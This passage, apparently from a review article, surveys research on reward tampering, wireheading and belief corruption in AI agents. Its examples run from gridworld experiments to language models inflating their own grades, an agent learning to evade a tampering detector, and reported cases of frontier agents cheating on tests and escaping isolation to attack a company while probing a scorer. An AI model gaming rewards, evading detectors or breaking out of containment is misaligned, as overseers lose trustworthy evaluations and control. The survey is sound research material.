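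The choice between the two designs makes little difference when an agent's beliefs affect the world only through its decisions, because the same updates then serve its goal and keep its beliefs accurate. The choice matters more in cases like the umbrella maker's. A protected component would leave that agent 0.1 a day worse off, which its designers might accept in return for predictions they could rely on. But the agent would gain by removing the protection, so the designers would have to make it strong enough to prevent that.

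### The Epistemic Integrity Theorem

Axionic Agency, a series on AI, includes a recent argument that a certain kind of agent cannot coherently choose to make its own beliefs worse. *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)*, a set of reader's notes from January 2026, summarises the argument. According to *The Axionic Commitments — Notes*, a companion paper in the series lists David McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 as its authors.

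The argument concerns agents that get around their own rules. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to do anything with more than a 1% chance of killing someone, and the agent's best model puts the risk of an action it wants to take at 2%. The agent could switch to a more optimistic model that puts the risk at 0.5%, then act without breaking the rule. The notes' term for this is "epistemic laundering".

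To prevent it, the theorem requires any model M that the agent adopts to satisfy

Score(M) ≥ BestScore − κ(stakes)

The score measures only how well a model's predictions match observations, not how much computing the model needs, how fast it runs or how useful it is. BestScore is the score of the best model available to the agent, and κ is a tolerance that shrinks as the stakes rise. For example, suppose the score is minus the average squared error, and the van's agent has two models, one with an error of 0.09 and one that needs less computing but has an error of 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent could use the second model for ordering napkins, but with a tolerance of 0.02, it could not use that model for deciding whether the brakes were safe.

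The agent cannot lower the standard by deleting its best model, because any model it could easily rebuild or retrieve still counts as available. It can endorse switching to a model with a new ontology only if it can translate the new model's predictions into terms it can compare with the old ones.

The conclusion follows almost directly from how the argument defines its agents. It applies to "reflectively closed" agents, which by definition endorse a change only if it meets the standard above. The van's agent could earn more by fixing its belief in rain at 1. That belief has an average squared error of 0.4, compared with about 0.16 if the agent reads the forecast, so the change meets the standard only if the tolerance is at least 0.24. An agent that maximises expected utility would make the change even if it failed the standard, and the theorem implies only that such an agent is not reflectively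 closed.

*Sequence 12* (2026), a summary of the series, describes the results as conditions under which certain changes never become options for an agent, whatever it prefers. The notes on the commitments add that every claim in the series depends on a list of assumptions, and that the framework does not cover anyone who rejects one of them. To use the theorem, designers would first have to show that their system is an agent of this kind, or build the standard into it as a protected component.

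The notes also state that the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's evidence is uncorrupted. A delusion box could therefore defeat the standard, because Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would score perfectly on the observations the box faked.

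## Experiments with small learning agents and learned world models

The agents in the formal models work out in advance that tampering would benefit them. Most agents in experiments have been simpler ones that learned by trial and error to repeat whatever brought them reward. The experimenters placed a way of tampering where the agents were likely to come across it. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small neural networks.

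### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small game based on the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent gets a reward for the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered.

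An agent that actually waters the plants cannot match this. A plant it watered 20 steps ago has only a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of still being wet, so the agent will usually see some dry plants on its rounds.

The researchers judged the agents by a second score, hidden from the agents, that counted the plants actually watered. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps, with 20 random starting points each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket, earning high rewards but doing badly on the hidden score.

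Both algorithms are model-free, so they learn from experience instead of planning. Rainbow starts by moving at random, and the share of random moves falls to 1% over 900,000 steps. In such a small grid, it will eventually walk into the bucket square. Its reward then goes up, so it raises its reward estimates for the moves that led there and makes those moves more often. It can learn to do this without understanding what the bucket does. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning.

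The experiment also doesn't show what the agent believes, because an agent that was fooled would behave the same way as one that knew the plants were dying. The agent's network receives only the latest observation or two, so once the bucket is on, it has no record of which plants were dry.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, because the agent has no way to tell a bucket that hides dry plants from a clever solution such as a sprinkler. They reply that designers will make such mistakes in real reward functions, and that some agents, such as those with decoupled feedback, could still do the right thing. They add that an agent has a reason to fix weaknesses that reduce its reward, but no reason to correct a fault in the reward function.

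Agents in the tomato garden can behave badly without tampering. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent learned its reward function from 1,800 preferences between attempts at the task. The true function rewarded only the first visit to each plant, but the learned one rewarded every visit, so the agent stayed at a single plant. The agent saw the garden accurately and was exploiting an error in its reward function.

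Researchers still use the environment. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses it to test a defence against reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same task to language models.

### An agent that impairs itself

In another of the 2017 grids, the agent can change its own behaviour. A gold coin is worth 50 points and ends the game, and each step costs 1 point. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points. If the agent drinks it, 90% of its later moves become random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin.

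Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a different learning rule, called Sarsa, learned to walk around it. The usual rule calculates an action's value as if the agent will make the best possible moves afterward, so the value includes the whisky's 5 extra points but not the effect of the drunken wandering. Sarsa uses the agent's actual next move, including random moves.

The two versions resemble the ignorant and realistic agents in the proofs of goal preservation. But the realistic agent can predict the effect of a change, whereas the Sarsa agent had to drink the whisky many times during training to learn to avoid it.

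### Planners with a very large prize

*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a program that runs approximate versions of AIXI in small grids. These agents plan by searching through possible futures. They know the layout of the grid except for the location of a dispenser that gives reward. In one version, a blue tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle.

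Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added three more kinds of blue tile:

- The agent's reward function changes so that every state earns the maximum.
- The agent's observations change so that it always seems to be surrounded by gold.
- The process that produces observations changes so that every square appears to contain gold.

The simulated agents chose to wirehead in each version. Those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they took it consistently when the researchers let them plan far enough ahead. An agent that looks eight moves ahead has no reason to walk to a tile twelve moves away, because it never considers a future in which it reaches the prize.

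This is better evidence of planned tampering than the bucket, but the result is unsurprising given the size of the prize. An agent that gave the tile only a one-in-a-billion chance of working would still expect 10⁷ from it, ten times an honest total of a million.

None of the tiles changes the agent's beliefs, a case that Majha and colleagues discuss but do not test. They imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes the room is tidier, and that could edit this belief in its memory. They find it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have any incentive to do this. According to the causal analysis, it would if its reward depended on its later beliefs, but not if it evaluated its plans using its current beliefs.

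### A prize with a limit

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which tampering can earn only a little. The agent earns up to 1 point if it picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. It also has three "needs", for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 0.75. The agent gains reward when its drive falls and loses the same amount when its drive rises. One action, the reset, sets all three needs to zero.

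The first reset earns 0.75. If the drive then climbs to 0.2, the agent loses 0.2, and a second reset only recovers that loss. However often the agent uses the reset, it can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. It can earn more by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks and found that this combination would earn at least 1.46 in every layout at the growth rates used for training with a reset.

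A good planner would therefore tamper a little and still do the task, but the trained agents rarely did the task. With the reset available, they learned to reach the goal in only 2 of 80 runs of the main task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset made little difference, with 3 successes in 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.1 the agents learned to reach the goal in every run. In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect planner would have stopped using the reset at a penalty of just over 0.01 when needs grew slowly.

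Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the agents did not consistently choose the reset. Their choices stayed close to random, and an agent choosing randomly among seven actions would use the reset about once every seven steps. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task, which is a different failure from learning to exploit a shortcut. The result comes from a single-author preprint. Metoyer fixed the predictions in advance and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, but calculated the 1.46 figure only after the experiments.

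### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the reward itself part of the environment, rather than adding a special object, such as a bucket or a blue tile, to an otherwise secure game. Its agents move around a three-dimensional room, collecting apples. The program has no separate channel for reward. It records each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent learns from that distance. If the agent pushes one of the blocks, it corrupts the next reading, and if it pushes the other, which marks the zero point, it corrupts every later reading too.

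*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared several agents in this room. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, but collecting it ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true values ever differed by more than 10.

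| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

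Q-learning estimates a score for each action, while a policy gradient adjusts the probability of each action directly.

The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent with a secure reward gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, a rough estimate of the accident rate. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order, so they recommend comparing each design with a baseline like the secure-reward agent.

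The 78% figure also depends on the room. Kumar and colleagues expect more accidental tampering when the feedback depends on things the agent must handle anyway, and less when designers isolate the feedback. Each result is an average of two training runs, and the ordinary learner's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points between runs.

### Training against a detector

The agent with the penalty shows how a good detector can fail. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering when tested on an ordinary learner it had not seen before. They then used the network in training, lowering the agent's reward when tampering seemed likely and ending the episode when the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%.

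The agent eventually learned to evade the detector by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of carrying one away. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. The detector had been accurate for the kind of tampering it was trained on, but training the agent against it rewarded any kind of tampering that the detector missed.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system. They warn that a detector may catch tampering early in training and then stop finding any, which would look like success even if the agent had only learned to evade the detector.

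### Separating the question from the action

Approval feedback scores how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to pick the highest-scoring action at each step. The agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. In the experiment, the approval agents collected apples as intended until a block came within reach, and then moved it.

Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive. The agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that feedback. This is a version of the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues proposed for corrupted rewards.

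For example, suppose an agent beside a block can either collect an apple, which should score 1, or push the block, which should score 0 but adds 10 to the next reading. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. The table shows the average reading for each action.

| Action | Deserved score | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the apple | 1 | 1 | (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 |
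| Push the block | 0 | 10 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, pushing the block seems better. With decoupled approval, the agent is equally likely to be pushing the block whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5 and the apple stays 1 point ahead. In general, if the agent tampers with probability p and this adds c to every reading, the average reading for an action k is

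δ(k) + p · c

where δ(k) is the score the action deserves. The second term is the same for every action, so it does not affect which one looks best.

The proof assumes that tampering raises all the scores equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own scores. For instance, an assistant might flatter a user into approving of flattery. If pushing the block added 10 only to questions about pushing, its average reading would be 5 and the apple's would be 1, so the agent would learn to push. But if the agent initially pushed the block only 5% of the time, pushing would average 0.5, and the agent would learn to choose the apple. They suspect that decoupled approval can work without the strict assumption when such actions are rare enough, but they do not prove it.

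Most of the drop in tampering in the experiment came from approval, which alone cut it from 78% to 26% or 18%. Decoupling then brought it down to 12% or 6%. The approval scores came from the agent trained on a secure reward, which had already learned the task. In practice, people would have to supply these scores, including for actions that the agent being trained never took.

### Winning at an imagined game

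An agent can also get a false high score without changing its real inputs, by training in a simulation that contains errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) demonstrates this with a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. From these, they trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller to choose moves, using these predictions in place of the game. Their search method tried many versions of the controller and favoured those that survived longest.

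In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which was not possible in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

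To make this harder, they varied the randomness of the predictions through a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples events with their learned probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely event, and higher temperatures make unlikely events more common. The table gives the average scores, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
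|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The controller that did best in the real game had scored less than half the maximum in the model.

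Randomness helped in two ways. First, it made the imagined monsters dangerous again. At a temperature of 0.1 they never fired, whatever the controller did, so a controller trained at that setting had no need to learn to dodge. Temperature usually works by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling. A 10% chance of a fireball becomes about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and less than one in a billion at 0.1, but 13% at 1.15.

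Randomness also made the model's errors harder to exploit. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of predictions fails when the predictions vary, while dodging works across many variations. But too much randomness makes the imagined game so hard that the controller learns little, so the temperature has to be tuned.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The Doom controller's cheating is easy to expose because its score collapses as soon as it plays the real game, whereas the tomato agent keeps getting high rewards for as long as it wears the bucket. Another difference is that the controller exploited errors already in its world model and did not corrupt the model. The optimiser that flooded the greenhouse, for which the world model was part of the environment, also exploited existing errors.

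### Remedies for model exploitation

Ha and Schmidhuber discuss several other remedies. A model can estimate how uncertain its own predictions are, which helps but does not fully solve the problem. Designers can also train a policy in the model and then finish training it in the real environment.

The designers can also alternate between the two. The agent plays the real game with its current policy, the designers retrain the model on the new recordings, and the policy then trains in the improved model. If the policy relies on making fireballs vanish, the new recordings will show fireballs that do not vanish, and retraining on them will correct the model where the policy was exploiting it. One round was enough for the simple tasks in *World Models*, but Ha and Schmidhuber expect harder tasks to need more.

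They also suggest rewarding the agent for visiting places where the model predicts badly, since it needs more data there. This could bring back the knowledge-seeking agent's trouble with noise. Metoyer recounts that Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for prediction error and gave it a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned the task.

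Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that process both images and text, including GPT-5, choose whether to consult a simulator. Some did so in fewer than 1% of cases. In tasks that involved acting in an environment, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had access to the simulator.

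These failures were not model exploitation, since the simulator in the acting tasks was an exact copy of the real environment and had no errors to exploit. Qian and colleagues trace the problem to the agents, which asked for unhelpful simulations, misread the results or failed to act on them consistently. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, by contrast, had to use its model, and training rewarded it for exploiting the model's errors. An agent that seldom consults a simulator has less opportunity to exploit its errors, but it also gains little from its accurate predictions.

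## Evidence from language models: experiments and incident reports

Language models give researchers more to examine than gridworld agents do, because they can grade their own work, write out their reasoning and keep notes for later use. A gridworld agent only moves around, so researchers cannot ask it whether it believes its tomato plants are watered. However, the text a language model produces may not match what it represents internally.

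### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The table shows the three training conditions and, for summaries, the average gap between grade and accuracy.

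| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward | Grade minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | – |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

The last two conditions use the same prompt, so comparing them separates the effect of being rewarded by a grade from the effect of giving one.

Africa and Ting prove that a reward-maximising agent should inflate its grade, for the same basic reason that Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box. The trained models behaved much as the proof predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for both in the Control condition. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks when its grades determined its reward, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic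 right while inflating its grades. Both outcomes are possible because answer quality no longer affected the reward.

The reward accounts for only part of the 0.92 gap, since models whose grades had no effect still overrated their summaries by 0.55. Part of the remaining 0.37 comes from less accurate summaries. If the Honest models were about as accurate as the Control model, that part is roughly 0.15, and higher grades account for the rest.

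Some of the 0.55 may come from the use of ROUGE to measure accuracy. ROUGE counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the Honest models' grades were close to their accuracy or below it.

### Why a high grade does not show a changed belief

The training method makes an output more probable when its reward is higher than the recent average. Suppose that average is 0.7 and the model is grading a summary. Its reward is the grade it gives, regardless of the summary's quality, so training makes grades like 0.9 more likely and grades like 0.5 less likely.

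The model could therefore learn to write "1" while still representing the summary as poor, much as a chess-playing agent that has tampered with its sensor can still represent the game as lost. It could also come to represent the summary as excellent. Africa and Ting measured answers, grades and rewards, which would be the same in both cases.

A better test would use a decision that training had not rewarded. For example, researchers could let the model exchange its summary for another and base the reward on real quality. A model that believed its inflated grade would keep a bad summary. The result might still be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a change of context can easily alter a language model's beliefs or prompt it to play a role, and that researchers struggle to tell which has happened.

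The experiment also gave the models direct control of their reward, so it does not show that they would find a way to control it on their own. Africa and Ting note that they tested only small models and a very simple form of tampering. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### Reasoning that leads to the rewarded answer

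Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training that rewards a particular answer may also change the reasoning that precedes it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one setting, and for recommending risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or larger delayed payoffs in the other four.

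After training, the model received a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite behaviour. The more training a model had received, the less it followed the constitution and the more it engaged in motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion and plays down the reasons against it. In one case, the principle was to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year".

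A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning can accurately record a biased process, so a model might sincerely believe its own distorted argument. That would resemble a corrupted belief more closely than an inflated grade does. But the model might instead have settled on the answer first and then written an argument to fit.

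The main version of the experiment encouraged this by asking the model which response it thought was right before it worked through the constitution. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the constitution, it complied more often, though compliance still fell during training in most settings. They ran each experiment only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs that a model had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favours answer B. If a model switched to the hinted answer because of the hint but did not mention the hint in its reasoning, they counted this as motivated reasoning.

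They then trained probes to predict these switches from the model's activations. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes did about as well as another language model that read the whole argument. This suggests that the model was often inclined towards the hinted answer from the start. It does not prove that the model had already decided, because the probes might have detected only that it was unsure and therefore easy to sway. The study also used hints in the prompt, not reinforcement learning.

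Neither study shows a model choosing to mislead itself. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, biased reasoning could become more common simply because it accompanied rewarded answers.

### A belief altered from outside

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) studied what a model does after one of its beliefs has been corrupted. Ou asked six open reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write haikus, and altered their internal activations to represent a different topic from the one requested. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would write one about a quark.

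When Ou asked the models to repeat the request word for word, they gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table shows the haiku topics for the four models whose final answers were easiest to score.

| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
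| Re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

Some models explained the conflict by inventing a mistake by the user. One model, asked about a quark, reasoned that the user had "corrected themselves" and now wanted to know about antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. In the model that Ou examined most closely, such stories appeared in 8% of responses to the vague warning and 46% of those to the warning that named the true topic. In other responses, the model stated the injected topic as fact.

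These models may have misread the prompt instead of holding a false belief about it, but Ou gives two reasons to think more than misreading was involved. First, the models still got the topic wrong in seven of eight cases when the alteration left both the request and the warning untouched. Second, the same warning did correct the model when the wrong topic was written in the prompt as ordinary text.

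An agent may therefore be unable to detect a corrupted belief by examining itself, because it would check the belief against the representation that has changed. In one model, Ou induced a self-check by the same method used to induce the false topic, and the self-check recovered the true topic in none of 24 attempts. Accurate evidence did not reliably help either, because the models interpreted it to fit what they already believed. The van's agent that was almost certain of rain had a similar problem with forecasts of dry weather.

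In a few other examples, a follow-up message stating the true request did lead to the right output, but the model's reasoning still treated the message as a change of mind by the user. Ou concludes that designers need checks outside the model.

Ou altered the models, which neither chose the change nor had an incentive to make it, so this was not self-tampering. The experiment suggests that an agent might fail to repair a corrupted belief, but not that it would corrupt one. The result also may not apply to the most advanced models. Ou cites research in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had added to their activations, but those models could compare the concept with an intact representation of their input. It is unknown whether models trained to report on their internal states would detect Ou's kind of change.

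### Memories that agents write for themselves

Agents built on language models often keep notes in a memory that they consult during later tasks, so they can influence their own later beliefs without anyone altering their activations. If a grade is stored in that memory, the agent may later treat it as evidence.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store scored attempts at a task and reuse them as examples. When no correct answers are available, the agent or a similar model has to supply the scores. Wrong attempts often get scores that are too high, so the agent trusts them too much.

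In one version of their model, the agent retrieves an attempt with probability proportional to

exp(Q / T)

where Q is the stored score and T controls how strongly the agent prefers high scores. Suppose T is 0.5 and the memory holds nine correct attempts with a score of 1 and one wrong attempt. If the wrong attempt has a score of 0, the agent retrieves it 1.5% of the time. If the agent has given it 0.8, this rises to 6.9%. Even if scores do not affect which attempts the agent retrieves, a high score can make it rely more on a wrong one.

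The researchers tested an agent that turned questions into database queries. It got 52.4% right without a memory, 54.0% with a memory it had graded itself, and 56.9% when a correction lowered inflated scores. The self-graded memory was therefore useful despite its errors. Regrading the attempts with a stronger model was not enough to correct the scores, because that model tended to misgrade the same attempts. Decoupled feedback has a similar weakness when the sources meant to check one another share a fault.

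An agent can also mislead its later self even when the facts are available. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 current models 256 made-up tasks, each with two tools and a long record of how often each tool had worked. In the main test, an earlier run had used the better tool, which failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, then a new session of the same model saw both the lesson and the full record and chose a tool.

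One more failure should hardly affect the choice between a tool that has worked in 270 of 300 runs and one that works 60% of the time, because it only lowers the better tool's success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. Yet the new sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson, which added no evidence to the record, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note.

The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent of one another. Without that statement, it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool had just broken, so not every such choice was a clear mistake. The models also differed widely, and the estimated effect was small or close to zero for five of the 11. The rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when the instructions for writing lessons were the same after successes and failures and allowed the conclusion that nothing needed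 to change.

Nakayashiki's models used each lesson only once. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later attempts, which the agent then uses to write the rule into memory again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured a loop of this kind. Their agents answered questions using stored records, then added their answers to the same store, from which nothing was ever deleted. If f is the share of false records, the average change at each step is

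(G(f) − f) / n

where G(f) is the probability that the next record is false and n is the number of records. Suppose half the records are false. If the agent's next answer has a 0.7 chance of being false, the false share tends to rise, and if the chance is 0.3, it tends to fall.

The researchers started many of the stores with 90% false records. All but 3.6% of the 220 runs ended with either few false records or almost only false ones. More capable models were also affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs. When every record the agent retrieved was false, it copied the falsehood about 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well, but only 41% for those it knew best.

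One attempted remedy was to accept new records only if they agreed with the existing ones. This made matters worse because most of the existing records were false, and every model ended with about 99% of its stored records false. Chen and colleagues do not claim that agents in ordinary use fail this often. They planted the first false records themselves, and the results changed considerably when they used a different retrieval method.

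Keeping the original records may be a better defence than repeatedly summarising them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to choose what to do with their memories kept individual episodes by default, and did better than agents forced to condense them into general lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes writing general rules only when a task needs them, then discarding the rules and keeping the original records.

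These experiments are consistent with the argument that a planning agent has no incentive to give itself false memories, because an agent with every reason to keep an accurate memory may still lack the ability to do so. The agents studied by Nakayashiki, Chen and colleagues, and Asadolahi and colleagues gained nothing from their errors and usually did worse because of them.

### Reports from tests of advanced models

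METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

METR tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR also noted that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

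In August, METR (2026) reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. According to the version published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

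METR's June post describes no case of a model corrupting its own beliefs. The agents' error in the August findings appears to have been an ordinary mistake, which gave them no advantage and led them to work on a problem that did not exist. They were trying to learn more about the scorer, because gaming a test requires accurate beliefs, as does covering a camera with fake diamonds.
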